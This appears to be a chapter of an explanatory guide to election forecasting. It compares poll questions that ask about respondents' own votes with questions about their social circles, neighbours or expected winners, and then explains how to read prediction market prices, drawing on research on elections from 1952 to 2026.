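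A dissenting poll should normally go into the average like any other. If one poll out of ten is 5 points away from the other nine, including it moves the average by half a point. A dissenting poll deserves more weight if its method could plausibly avoid an error the others share and has already worked in more than one election. When polls with different methods disagree persistently, as they did over Brexit, the gap is also a reason to use a larger standard deviation. If the favorite leads by 3 points, increasing the standard deviation from 5 points to 7 raises the underdog's chance of winning from 27 percent to 33 percent.

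## Asking people how others will vote

Weighting can't fully correct a poll that misses one candidate's supporters, but the people who do answer may know some of the people who don't. Pollsters can therefore ask respondents who they think will win (an expectation question) or how their contacts will vote (a social-circle question). An ordinary survey can include either question alongside the one about the respondent's own vote, so researchers can check which answers from the same people came closest to the result.

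The American National Election Study has asked "Who do you think will be elected President in November?" since 1952. The social-circle question is newer. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, told respondents to think of the adult friends, relatives, colleagues and acquaintances they had been in touch with during the past month. Respondents estimated what percentage of these contacts were likely to vote, and then what share of those voters would choose each candidate. Some pollsters ask about neighbours instead, though most people probably know less about their neighbours' politics than about their friends'.

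### How answers about other people can correct a sample

In the earlier example of a tied race, A's supporters make up 52.6 percent of the sample, so the own-intention question gives A a false lead of about 5 points. If 70 percent of each person's contacts support the same candidate as that person, A's supporters will say that 70 percent of their contacts back A, and B's supporters will say that 30 percent do. The average is 0.526 × 70 + 0.474 × 30 = 51.0 percent for A, which reduces the false lead to about 2 points.

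In a tied race like this one, with *h* for the share of contacts who agree with the respondent:

false lead from the social-circle question = false lead from the own-intention question × (2*h* − 1)

The social-circle question removes the false lead if people's contacts are evenly split (*h* = 0.5), but repeats the poll's error in full if nobody knows anyone on the other side (*h* = 1). The 70 percent in the example is realistic. Galesic and colleagues report that in August 2016, the social circles of future Trump voters were 68 percent like-minded and those of future Clinton voters 71 percent.

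Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues (2025), in *Network topology effects on the social circle polls*, found a similar pattern in simulations. They generated electorates of 100,000 people with about 50 contacts each, and polled 1,000 people in each. Asking people how their contacts would vote predicted the winner about as often as asking how they would vote themselves, or up to 20 percent more often. The advantage shrank towards zero as the two camps had less contact with each other. The simulated respondents knew exactly how their contacts would vote, so the gain in real surveys will probably be smaller.

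There is some direct evidence that asking people how others will vote reaches people whom pollsters miss. For *Combining survey questions with a Bayesian bootstrap method yields accurate election forecasts* (2022), Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 5,351 members of a survey panel in 2020 about the age and education of their contacts. The contacts they described matched the American population better than the panel members themselves did, even after weighting. Respondents whose contacts were more like their state's population also gave a more accurate picture of its vote.

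Social-circle questions may also help when people don't want to admit an unpopular choice, since someone embarrassed to support a candidate can still say that friends do. The evidence for this is weaker. Olsson and colleagues estimated the number of "hidden" voters by asking respondents how many of their contacts might be reluctant to reveal their views, so the estimate relies on respondents' guesses about other people.

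Finally, asking each respondent about many people reduces sampling error. In one of the 2016 polls that Galesic and colleagues analysed, the standard error on Clinton's share was 1.22 points for the own-intention question and 0.78 for the social-circle question. A pollster using only the own-intention question would need about 2.4 times as many interviews to get the smaller error.

Expectation questions reduce the effect of sampling error in a different way. The economists David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, treat each respondent as someone who perceives the coming vote share with a random error and names whichever candidate seems to have more than half. They estimate that this error has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the typical respondent knows very little. If *v* is a candidate's percentage of the vote and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution:

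share who expect the candidate to win = Φ((*v* − 50)/15)

A candidate who will get 52 percent of the vote should have about 55 percent of respondents expecting a win. Because that majority is larger, a small sample is less likely to point to the wrong winner. In a random sample of 38 people, there is about a 60 percent chance that most intend to vote for the candidate, but about a 74 percent chance that most expect the candidate to win. With 1,000 people, those chances rise to 90 percent and almost 100 percent. This assumes that respondents make independent errors. If they all get their expectations from the same news, interviewing more of them won't help.

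### The record of expectation questions

Rothschild and Wolfers compared the two questions using answers from 13,208 respondents to the American National Election Study, covering 345 state-level presidential races in ten election years between 1952 and 2008. Their earlier draft (Rothschild and Wolfers 2011) reported that 58.0 percent of respondents intended to vote for the candidate who won their state, while 68.5 percent expected that candidate to win. The candidate whom the majority expected to win did so in 279 races, and the candidate whom the majority intended to vote for won in 239. In the 77 races where only one of the two questions identified the winner, the expectation question did so 60 times.

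Small samples probably explain much of this gap, since the average state had only 38 respondents. Even when people were asked after the election how they had voted, their answers gave the right winner in only 70 percent of the races, compared with 81 percent for expectations. A modern polling average uses thousands of interviews, so it has much less sampling error for an expectation question to overcome.

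The advantage was also much smaller in the national samples, which usually had about 1,000 people or more. Most respondents expected the eventual winner in 12 of 15 presidential elections and intended to vote for the winner in 11. The three elections in which the expectation question failed were 1960, 1980 and 2000. The vote was nearly tied in 1960 and 2000, but Reagan beat Carter by about 10 points in 1980, when only 46 percent of respondents had expected him to win. In the states that year, the expectation question did better than asking people how they would vote, but it was right in only 58 percent of them, its lowest share for any year in the data.

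Graefe (2014), in *Asking voters who they think will win*, makes a stronger claim for voters' expectations. In the journal article behind that piece, he found that a majority of respondents named the winner in 89 percent of 217 surveys between 1932 and 2012. Over the last 100 days of the seven campaigns from 1988 to 2012, vote-share forecasts based on expectation questions had an average error 51 percent smaller than that of polls and 6 percent smaller than that of prediction markets.

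The 51 percent probably overstates what a reader would gain just before a vote. Many of those polls were taken weeks or months earlier, when voting intentions swing more, and a reader today would normally look at an average instead of single polls. *Lessons Learned*, by Thompson-Collart, Cadieux and colleagues, summarises an older comparison by Lewis-Beck and Tien. That comparison covered 11 elections from 1956 to 1996 and found that each method picked nine winners, with similar errors in vote share.

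To get a vote share from an expectation question, one needs an equation fitted to past elections. PollyVote's *Citizen forecasts* gives one that includes data up to 2020 (the site also combines forecasts of many kinds):

V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

V is the incumbent party's percentage of the two-party popular vote, and E is the fraction of respondents who expect the incumbent party to win, counting only those who name one of the two main parties. Setting V to 50 gives E = (50 − 41.4)/15.9 = 0.54, so the incumbent party needs about 54 percent of these respondents to expect its victory for a forecast of half the vote. If only 52 percent expect it to win, the forecast is 49.7 percent, a narrow defeat.

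The equation also makes forecasts stable. When 10 percent more respondents expect the incumbent to win, the forecast share rises by only 1.6 points. Graefe shows that in 2012, individual polls ranged from a 3-point lead for Romney to an 18-point lead for Obama, while the expectation forecasts stayed between 1 and 6 points for Obama, who won by about 4. Because the equation lets forecasts move so little, they would look steady in any election, and they will do well as long as elections stay close.

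### Echoes and wishful thinking

Five days before the 2016 American election, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck (2016) predicted in *Using citizen forecasts* that Clinton would win 362 of the 538 electoral votes. They had asked 595 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who would be elected. Of those who named one of the two main candidates, 74.8 percent named Clinton. They used past elections to convert that share into 54.4 percent of the two-party vote, and then into electoral votes. Clinton got 51.1 percent and 232 electoral votes. The polling average they quoted for comparison was closer, implying 51.4 percent.

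They were a little unlucky that their last interviews were on 27 October, the day before the FBI announced it was reopening its investigation into Clinton's emails. Their formula for electoral votes also caused some of the miss, because it would have given Clinton about 276, enough to win the presidency, even with her true vote share. But neither problem explains the whole 3-point error in the popular vote. Even with the benefit of the 2016 result, PollyVote's equation turns 74.8 percent into a vote share of 53.3 percent.

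This probably happened because respondents had seen the same forecasts as everyone else. Gelman (2024) argues in *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* that asking who will win invites people to "spit back" what the news media have told them. Before the Brexit referendum, too, pollsters who asked this question usually found that more people expected Remain to win than Leave. If respondents copy the consensus, their answers can't warn of an upset.

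In the 2016 University of Southern California (USC) poll, which also included a question about social circles, respondents gave Clinton a 53.4 percent chance of winning and Trump 42.5 percent on average. Galesic and colleagues count this as a failure because the average favored the wrong candidate. Scored as a probability, however, the 42.5 percent for Trump earns a Brier score of 0.33, better than FiveThirtyEight's 0.51. This is not strong evidence that respondents could foresee the result. If half of a panel is confident of one candidate and half of the other, the average will be near 50 percent regardless of what they know, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25.

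By 2020 the error had reversed. In October, the polling firm Civiqs (2020) found that 41 percent of respondents expected Trump to win and 39 percent expected Biden to, although Biden was well ahead in the polls. The USC team warned at the time that people might expect a second surprise because they remembered the first. PollyVote's equation would have reduced the error. Trump was the incumbent and E was 41/80, or 0.51, so the equation gives him 49.5 percent of the two-party vote, compared with the little under 48 percent he received.

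Expectations favoured Trump again in 2024, at least early on. Thompson-Collart and colleagues surveyed 1,607 people between May and July and converted the answers into a forecast of 55 percent of the vote for Trump and 45 for Biden. Biden then withdrew, and they say nobody should judge the forecast against the result. The conversion also looks doubtful. They asked how likely each candidate was to win, divided each candidate's average by the total, and treated that fraction as his vote share. But a candidate who is 90 percent likely to win won't usually get 90 percent of the vote. In Florida this method gave Trump 67 percent, about 11 points more than he won there in November.

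Respondents also tend to expect the candidate they prefer to win, which researchers call wishful thinking. Graefe points out that undecided people and non-voters, whom voting-intention polls leave out, may be less prone to it. Rothschild and Wolfers doubt that this tendency is irrational. Democrats mostly know other Democrats, so those who judge from their friends will sensibly expect a better Democratic result than Republicans will.

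If that is right, a forecaster can allow for the lean. Rothschild and Wolfers made separate forecasts from the expectations of Democratic voters and of Republican voters. Both beat forecasts based on the voting intentions of the full sample. They conclude that expectation questions work best with small samples, when respondents have varied social networks, follow the campaign closely enough to know what their friends think, and don't rely too much on information that everyone shares. National elections with constant poll coverage often don't meet that last condition. The question probably works better in a local race with little polling or news coverage.

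### What happened when researchers asked about social circles

Answers to a social-circle question should be less likely to echo the news, because respondents describe people they know. Galesic and colleagues tested the question in two polls in the last days before the 2016 American election. The research firm GfK asked 1,822 likely voters which candidate they would choose, and the USC/Los Angeles Times poll asked 2,229 people for the percentage chance that they would vote for each candidate. Both polls also asked the same social-circle question.

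| 2016 forecast | Clinton's lead in the popular vote | Clinton's electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 2.1 points | 232 |
| Polling averages | 3.9 | 323 |
| GfK, own intention | 3.0 | 298 |
| GfK, social circle | 6.5 | 293 |
| USC, own intention | −1.5 | 305 |
| USC, social circle | −3.9 | 258 |

The USC social-circle answers were the only ones in the table that pointed to a Trump victory, which required 270 electoral votes. They also correctly predicted four of the five swing states that unexpectedly went to Trump, while the state polling averages predicted none.

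This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The USC social-circle answers predicted that Trump would win the popular vote by almost 4 points, but he lost it by 2. All five surprises went to Trump, so any survey that leaned towards him would have called several of them correctly. The survey had only 44 respondents per state, and their answers named the right winner in 77 percent of states, compared with 90 percent for the polling averages.

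The two polls were also 4.5 points apart on the own-intention question and more than 10 points apart on the social-circle question. The second gap is far larger than sampling error would explain. The calculation with the tied race suggested that asking about contacts should reduce a sample's lean, but in 2016 both polls were further from the true lead on that question.

Differences between the two camps may explain part of this. Just after the election, Trump voters in the USC panel said that 77 percent of their contacts had voted for Trump, while Clinton voters said that 68 percent of theirs had voted for Clinton. In a tied race, such answers would average 54.5 percent for Trump, a false lead of 9 points. Because friendship is mutual, two camps of about the same size with equally large circles should report about the same share of friends on the other side. The gap suggests that Trump voters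 overestimated how many of their friends agreed with them, or that the two groups' circles differed in size. Galesic and colleagues also raise the first possibility.

The social-circle question improved the forecast of the full vote, including minor candidates. GfK's average error per candidate fell from 3.3 points to 1.6, mostly because the own-intention question put minor candidates at 10.6 percent, while the social-circle question put them at 6.1, close to the actual 5.7. This could be very useful in a multiparty election, but it does little to help predict the winner of a race between two candidates.

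The same researchers, with various colleagues, have since tested the question in several countries. The 2020 figures are errors in the lead, and the others are average errors per party or candidate.

| Election | Own-intention error | Social-circle error | Error of polling average | Forecast published before the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 2017, first round | 1.6 points | 1.2 | 0.8 | No |
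| France 2017, runoff | 4.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 | No |
| Netherlands 2017 | 1.45 | 1.26 | Not compared | No |
| Sweden 2018 | 2.20 | 1.41 | Not compared | No |
| US president 2020 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Austria 2024 | 3.0 | 1.9 | Not compared | No |

The social-circle question had the smaller error every time. But before an election, readers can usually consult an average of many polls, which is harder to beat than one question in one survey. The polling average was more accurate in the first round in France. Olsson and colleagues found that the social-circle question and FiveThirtyEight's average had similar errors in the 2018 American House election.

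*Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) also reports a large error by the social-circle question in the 2017 Dutch election. The Labour Party fell from 38 seats to 9, with 5.7 percent of the vote. The social-circle question had put it at 14.0 percent, and the own-intention question at 10.2. The survey took place more than a month before the election, so some voters may have left the party later. People may also have been slow to notice that their friends had changed parties. If so, the social-circle question will tend to miss upsets in which voters suddenly abandon an established party.

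In Sweden, the social-circle question put the populist Sweden Democrats at 18.1 percent, close to their actual 17.5. The question about people's own voting intentions also overestimated the party's vote, at 19.0 percent. If its supporters had been hiding from pollsters, that question should have underestimated it.

The 2020 American test is the most valuable because the researchers registered their forecasts beforehand. Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points. According to Nieman Lab's *Election polls are more accurate if they ask participants how others will vote* (2020), the social-circle question predicted a lead of 3.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the own-intention question in the same poll and 8.4 for the average of national polls.

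Yet the same answers, sorted by state, pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College. The researchers said so a week before the vote, in Key (2020), *Two experimental poll questions may point to a Trump victory*. They warned that the poll had very few respondents in some states and wasn't designed for state forecasts. They also said the question had correctly predicted the winner of each state in 2016, which doesn't match the 77 percent in their paper.

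This was a false alarm, but a reasonable one. Answers to the social-circle question correctly indicated that the race was much closer than the polls suggested. Biden won the decisive state, Wisconsin, by less than 1 point, so he could well have lost the presidency if his national lead had been 3.4 points instead of 4.5. Raising Trump's chances in response would have improved a forecast, but predicting that he would win would have been a mistake.

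There is less evidence for 2024. *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where Galesic works, reports that the social-circle question again beat the own-intention question in the American election, but it gives no figures. The Austrian survey of 990 people came too late for the team to publish a forecast. In both elections, asking what percentage of all voters would choose each candidate did slightly better than the social-circle question. That is a form of expectation question, so it isn't settled whether social-circle or expectation questions predict better.

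### The neighbour polls of 2024

The most famous use of these ideas was private polling for a French trader who calls himself Théo. He bet so much on Trump through Polymarket, a prediction market, that it raised questions about the market's prices. He believed that polls were missing "shy" Trump voters. According to Nocera's *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*, he had read about social-circle polling and had already bet $30 million when he asked the polling firm YouGov, on 15 October 2024, to run something similar in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. At the end of October, after seeing results, he raised his stake to $80 million, and he eventually won $85 million.

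YouGov later reported that it had interviewed 1,000 likely voters in each of the three states and 600 in North Carolina between 24 October and 4 November. Besides the usual questions, it asked respondents what percentage of their neighbourhood's votes would go to Harris and what percentage to Trump. Trump led in all four states in the neighbourhood answers, and he won all four. When respondents said how they themselves would vote, he led only in North Carolina and Wisconsin.

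The neighbourhood question got the right answer, but its margins were far too favourable to Trump. In every state, the actual result fell outside the 95 percent interval for that question and inside the interval for the question about people's own voting intentions. YouGov concludes that the method "just happened" to get the right answer, since answers that lean heavily towards Trump will point to the winner in any close state he wins. YouGov may have some interest in defending ordinary polls, but it was reporting on its own surveys, and the margins support its view.

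YouGov also compared the answers with the actual vote in each respondent's postal area. People knew roughly how their area voted, but supporters of both candidates mostly overestimated their candidate's local support. Trump supporters were less accurate than Harris supporters, especially in Democratic areas. If one side overestimates its local support more than the other does, the errors won't cancel out in the average.

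The neighbour question had also favoured Trump in the previous election. In October 2020, Fox News (2020) reported that 49 percent of registered voters thought their neighbours supported Trump and 38 percent thought they supported Biden. When the same poll asked voters about their own intentions, Biden led by 10 points. As a commenter on Gelman's post pointed out, Théo would have lost a lot of money if he had bet according to the neighbour question in 2020.

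In 2022 the Marist poll for National Public Radio added two questions about the House elections. Voters were about evenly split on whom they would vote for themselves. But Republicans led by 12 points when Marist asked how respondents' friends, family and coworkers would vote, and by 10 points when it asked who would win. Among people who would definitely vote, those leads were 16 and 14 points. Republicans won the national House vote by only about 3 points. Gelman suggests that Republicans may have been more open about their politics, or may have larger social circles, so that more respondents would have had them in mind.

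Gelman also cites a 1989 study by Carroll Glynn, which found that people tended to see their neighbours as more conservative than themselves. That was long before Trump, so shyness about supporting him can't be the whole explanation. If Americans' answers about their neighbours usually lean right, a forecaster would have to subtract the usual lean before interpreting a Republican lead. Estimating that lean requires results from several elections with the same question wording, which nobody seems to have used in 2024.

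Gelman says Théo got lucky, "but it's not just luck", since he had to decide what to make of the surveys. That seems fair. Théo had also noticed that the polls understated Trump in 2020, and he could have reached the same conclusion from that alone. Because the polls mostly overstated the Democrats from 2014 to 2024, a survey question with a Republican lean would often have moved a forecast in the right direction. According to Morris, the polls understated the Democrats in 2012 and in the 2026 midterms, when the same lean would have made the error worse.

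## Reading prediction market prices

The French trader who paid for neighbour polls in 2024 used them to bet on Polymarket, whose prices people were already reading as Trump's chance of winning. A price of 58 cents often means a chance close to 58 percent, but the price also depends on fees, interest rates and how much money a few people are willing to risk.

Five exchanges come up repeatedly. Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, is the largest. Kalshi is a regulated American exchange that first listed election contracts in October 2024. PredictIt, also American, limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016 and 2024. Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against one another instead of against a bookmaker. The University of Iowa has run the Iowa Electronic Markets since 1988, with a limit of $500 per trader.

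### How trading sets a price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Lula wins costs 19 cents, and a trader thinks Lula has a 35 percent chance. The contract is worth 35 cents to her on average, so she expects to make 16 cents by buying it. Another trader puts up the other 81 cents and collects the full dollar if Lula loses. If more people want to buy at 19 cents than to sell, sellers can ask for more, and the price rises until the two sides match.

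Traders who put in more money have more influence on the price. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use as their benchmark a market in which the price equals the average belief, weighted by the dollars behind it. In such a market, if traders with $800,000 between them think Flávio Bolsonaro has a 90 percent chance and traders with $200,000 think he has a 45 percent chance, the price will be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45 = 81 cents, whether the $800,000 belongs to 800 people or to one.

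Under other assumptions, the price need not equal the traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. Suppose every trader has the same budget and bets all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 81 cents, the favourite's backers put up 81 percent of the money, so they must be 81 percent of the traders. Each of them thinks the favourite's chance is above 81 percent, and everyone else thinks it is below. The average belief could then be as low as 66 percent (0.81²) or as high as 96 percent (2 × 0.81 − 0.81²). Real traders probably fall somewhere between the two models, since few stake everything they have.

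Neither model requires traders to resemble voters. Economists have long suspected that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price by betting against everyone else's mistakes. Crane and Strumpf tested this "marginal-trader hypothesis" with Kalshi's records of every election trade in the month before the 2024 vote. The traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73 percent of their money on Harris. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the politics of their home areas didn't predict which side they took.

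This is good evidence, but the researchers knew only how each trader's postal area had voted, not how the trader had. A young man betting on Trump from Brooklyn may be a Trump supporter who lives there. On PredictIt in 2016, where the researchers had traders' party registration, Democrats placed 36 percent of their shares on Trump and Republicans placed 58 percent. Crane and Strumpf blame PredictIt's $850 limit for that gap, because it stops well-informed traders from betting enough to correct the price. Kalshi supplied the 2024 data and has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

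### When the price isn't a probability

Fees are the simplest reason that contracts on near-certain winners stayed well below $1 on PredictIt, which used to take 10 percent of profits and 5 percent of withdrawals. Someone who bought a certain winner at 97 cents would make 3 cents, then pay 0.3 of a cent on the profit and about 5 cents to withdraw the money, so nobody would buy at that price just to collect the dollar.

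Traders also have to leave their money in the market until the election. If a savings account pays 4 percent a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 96 cents today. Prices for hopeless candidates stay too high for the same reason. To bet against a candidate priced at 4 cents, a trader must lock up 96 cents for a year to earn 4 cents, which she could have earned at the bank. A candidate priced at 4 cents a year before an election may therefore have almost no chance of winning.

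Some people like cheap bets with large payoffs, as they like lottery tickets. This helps produce the favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on outsiders cost too much and bets on favourites too little. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were persistently too close to 50 percent. A political contract at 80 cents has therefore tended to pay out more than 80 percent of the time. Correcting for this bias means raising the favourite's estimated chance of winning, which would have made the forecast of every upset worse.

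A few large traders can also move a price. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, while the French trader was building his position through several accounts, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5 percent, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the gap he caused. The economist Rajiv Sethi at first thought manipulation probably explained the prices, but withdrew the suggestion once it was known that the trader wanted to make money. The trader's bets therefore carried information, but the information came from only one person.

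Prices are hard to manipulate in a busy market because other traders can profit by betting against anyone who pushes a price away from a sensible level. According to the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices*, two researchers admitted trying and failing to manipulate the Iowa market in 2000, although such attempts can move prices briefly. Quiet markets have fewer traders to correct the price. Before the 2026 midterms, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) warned that most markets on individual races were so thinly traded that small bets could move the odds.

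Two exchanges can also show different prices because their contracts pay out on slightly different events. One might pay when news organisations call the race and the other when the winner takes office. Their prices should then differ a little, because the winner could die or face a legal challenge in between. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) identifies these differences in rules as a main source of the price gap between Polymarket and Kalshi in 2024.

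Agreement between exchanges, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the 2024 campaign and attributed nearly 85 percent of the price-relevant information to two of them, Polymarket and Betfair. Prices on the other seven mostly followed. Five exchanges that price a candidate at 60 percent are therefore far from independent, as were the 13 polls that had Clinton ahead in 2016.

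### The dispute over the Iowa market

The best-known case for prediction markets comes from Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), who ran the Iowa market. Their paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, studied the market's vote-share contracts, which pay according to a candidate's percentage of the vote. If a candidate gets 44 percent, the contract pays 44 cents, so the price is a forecast of the vote share, not the chance of winning. The markets were small, with between 155 and 790 active traders per election, and $46,237 changed hands in the busiest year.

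Berg and colleagues collected 964 national polls from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the candidates' shares in each poll, leaving out undecided voters and minor candidates, with the market price on the poll's last day of interviewing. The market was closer to the eventual result 74 percent of the time. More than 100 days before the vote, it was significantly more accurate than the polls in every election. In the last five days, its average error was 1.20 points, compared with 1.62 for the polls.

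Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept these numbers but think the comparison is unfair. A poll in May measures how people would vote in May. Large early leads have historically shrunk, so a sensible forecast from a 60–40 lead in May is well short of 60–40. Market prices beat raw polls because traders make this adjustment.

They therefore converted each poll into a forecast before comparing it with the market. For every day from 200 days before the vote to the last, they took earlier elections back to 1952 and fitted an equation:

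V = α + β × P

In the equation V = α + βP, V is the incumbent party's final share of the two-party vote minus 50, P is its share in the latest polls minus 50, and α and β are estimated separately for each day. Two hundred days before the election, β is below 0.4. Leaving α aside, a party at 60 percent in the polls would be forecast to win less than 54 percent (50 + 0.4 × 10). As the vote approaches, β rises and the forecast moves closer to the polls. The estimates for each election use only data from previous ones, so the forecasts rely only on information available at the time.

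| Comparison, 1988–2004 | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error of raw polls, last 200 days | 4.46 points |
| Average error of market vote-share prices, same days | 2.41 points |
| Elections in which daily converted polls beat the market on vote share | 3 of 5 |
| Elections in which a week's average of converted polls beat it | 4 of 5, with one tie |
| Elections in which converted polls beat the market on who would win | 4 of 4 |

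The last row covers a second Iowa market, where a contract paid $1 if its candidate won the popular vote. To compare this market with the polls, researchers used a bell curve to turn each vote forecast into a probability, much as one can turn a polling lead into the chance of an upset. The traders were mostly too cautious, expecting campaigns to change more than they usually do.

Berg and colleagues used raw polls because newspapers print them, experts disagree on how to adjust them, and many fields have no history from which to estimate an adjustment. The last reason is a good one, but it doesn't apply to American presidential elections, which have decades of polls. Erikson and Wlezien's comparison is the relevant one for a reader who can look up a forecast model. However, five elections are too few to settle the question, and the equation was chosen after the results were known, although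 the data used in it came from before then.

In *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, Erikson and Wlezien (2012) found that betting markets predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polls existed than afterwards. Perhaps traders once had to gather their own information and now mostly rely on polls. If so, markets are most useful when there are no polls, and will tend to repeat any polling errors when there are.

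### What the odds were before the test elections

The table shows the probability that markets gave, shortly before each vote, to the outcome that happened. The figures for Britain, Brexit and Australia are rough, because prices at Betfair and the bookmakers moved by several points within a day. The 2016 figures come from Hypermind and from PredictWise's market-based forecast. The 2024 figure is from Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026).

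| Vote | Outcome | Market's chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 2015 | Conservative majority | about 10% | about 0.81 |
| Brexit 2016 | Leave | about 15% | about 0.72 |
| US president 2016 | Trump | 11% to 22% | 0.79 to 0.61 |
| Britain 2017 | No Conservative majority | about 15% to 20% | 0.72 to 0.64 |
| Australia 2019 | Coalition re-elected | about 10% to 20% | 0.81 to 0.64 |
| US president 2024 | Trump | 58% | 0.18 |
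| Serbia 2026 | Student List | about 30% | 0.49 |
| Brazil 2026 | Lula | 19% | 0.66 |
| US Senate 2026 | Democratic control | about 76% | 0.06 |

The markets look bad here partly because most of these elections were chosen as upsets, and market odds help define what counts as an upset. A fairer test is whether the markets gave the underdog a better chance than the polls implied. In 2016 they gave Trump a lower chance than FiveThirtyEight's 28.6 percent. Before the Brexit referendum, the final polls disagreed about who was ahead, which hardly justified the 85 percent chance the markets gave Remain. In Australia, the final polls had Labor about 3 points ahead, which gives the Coalition a 27 percent chance if the error in that lead has a standard deviation of 5 points. The bookmakers were so much surer of a Labor win that one of them, Sportsbet, paid out on it two days before the vote.

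In each of these cases, the price was further from 50 percent than a cautious reading of the polls would suggest. Traders seem to have treated a narrow polling lead, or a widespread expectation among commentators, as more reliable than it was. The exception among the presidential races is 2024, when the markets leaned towards the winner while the models put the race close to even.

### How much 2024 proved

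Crane and Strumpf scored each forecaster every day from 7 October to 5 November 2024 and averaged the scores. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent would score 0.250.

| Forecaster | President, national | Seven swing states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
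| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

They also tested whether trading on each model's forecasts would have made money on Kalshi. Each day, a hypothetical trader bought whichever side was underpriced according to the model. In the national race, a trader using The Economist's model would have lost the entire stake, and traders using either of the other two models would have lost 92 cents of every dollar.

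The first two columns are much weaker evidence than 30 days and eight contests would normally be, because they cover only one presidential election, and Trump won all seven swing states in it. Kalshi's average price for him was about 57 percent, while the models put his chances at 50 or 51 percent. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models about 0.25, and the hypothetical traders would have made a large profit.

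Bayes' rule shows how far a single result should change someone's mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* starts with 90 percent confidence that Trump's true chance of winning was 50 percent, the estimate from forecasters without money at stake, and 10 percent confidence that it was 60 percent, the estimate from real-money markets. Trump's win was only slightly more likely under the second view, so the 90 percent falls to (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 88 percent. Someone who started out evenly split between the two estimates would become about 55 percent confident in the markets' estimate.

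The markets lose their advantage in the congressional races, which add more separate results. Their Senate scores nearly matched FiveThirtyEight's. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight did clearly better, and a trader who believed its model would have made 58 cents per dollar. Crane and Strumpf point out that Kalshi opened the House contracts only six days before the vote and that these contracts drew just $236,000, compared with $168 million for its two main presidential contracts. With so little to win, few people had reason to study the districts. This explanation is plausible, but six days of trading in one year aren't enough to rule out bad luck.

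Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim on weaker grounds in a better-known study, *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* They compared Polymarket's daily prices with the polls FiveThirtyEight collected, nationally and in the seven swing states. They fitted a time-series model to each source and projected it to election day from several earlier dates. From about 18 October, the Polymarket projection had Trump winning with its whole 95 percent range above 50 percent, but the average projection from the polls never did. They conclude that Polymarket was superior, particularly in the swing states, although neither source pointed clearly to a winner in Michigan and Wisconsin.

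The two lines measure different things. The Polymarket line is Trump's chance of winning, while the polling line appears to be the percentage of respondents who supported him. The paper describes the polling line as hovering around a 45 percent chance of his winning, but 45 percent support with some voters undecided isn't a 45 percent chance. Trump won with just under 50 percent of the national vote, so even a perfect poll, read this way, would have given him less than an even chance. Erikson and Wlezien objected to a less serious version of this comparison in the Iowa study, which at least compared vote shares with vote shares.

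Cutting and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied one market and one election, and the price moved towards Trump while the French trader was betting. They also mention that the Iowa market predicted a Harris win, which suggests that trading for money doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined over 2,500 political contracts on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent of Kalshi's and 67 percent of Polymarket's. These figures are based on prices on the eve of the election across all active political markets, according to a later abstract of the paper.

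The ranking partly reflects what each exchange lists. Polymarket in particular takes bets on things like a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he will say a certain word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these niche markets were the least accurate. After allowing for them, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference between Kalshi and Polymarket, though PredictIt was still more accurate. The measure is also crude, because it treats a losing favourite priced at 51 percent the same as one priced at 95 percent.

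Evidence from the 2024 presidential election markets casts doubt on the claim that prices absorb all available information. If they did, a Harris contract and a Trump contract should together cost $1, since one of them would almost certainly pay out. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, they didn't. If the two cost 98 cents, anyone could buy both and make 2 cents whichever candidate won. Such opportunities became more common in the last two weeks, when heavier trading should have removed them. Daily price changes on different exchanges were only weakly related, and prices in the national race often moved one way and then back, as if traders had overreacted.

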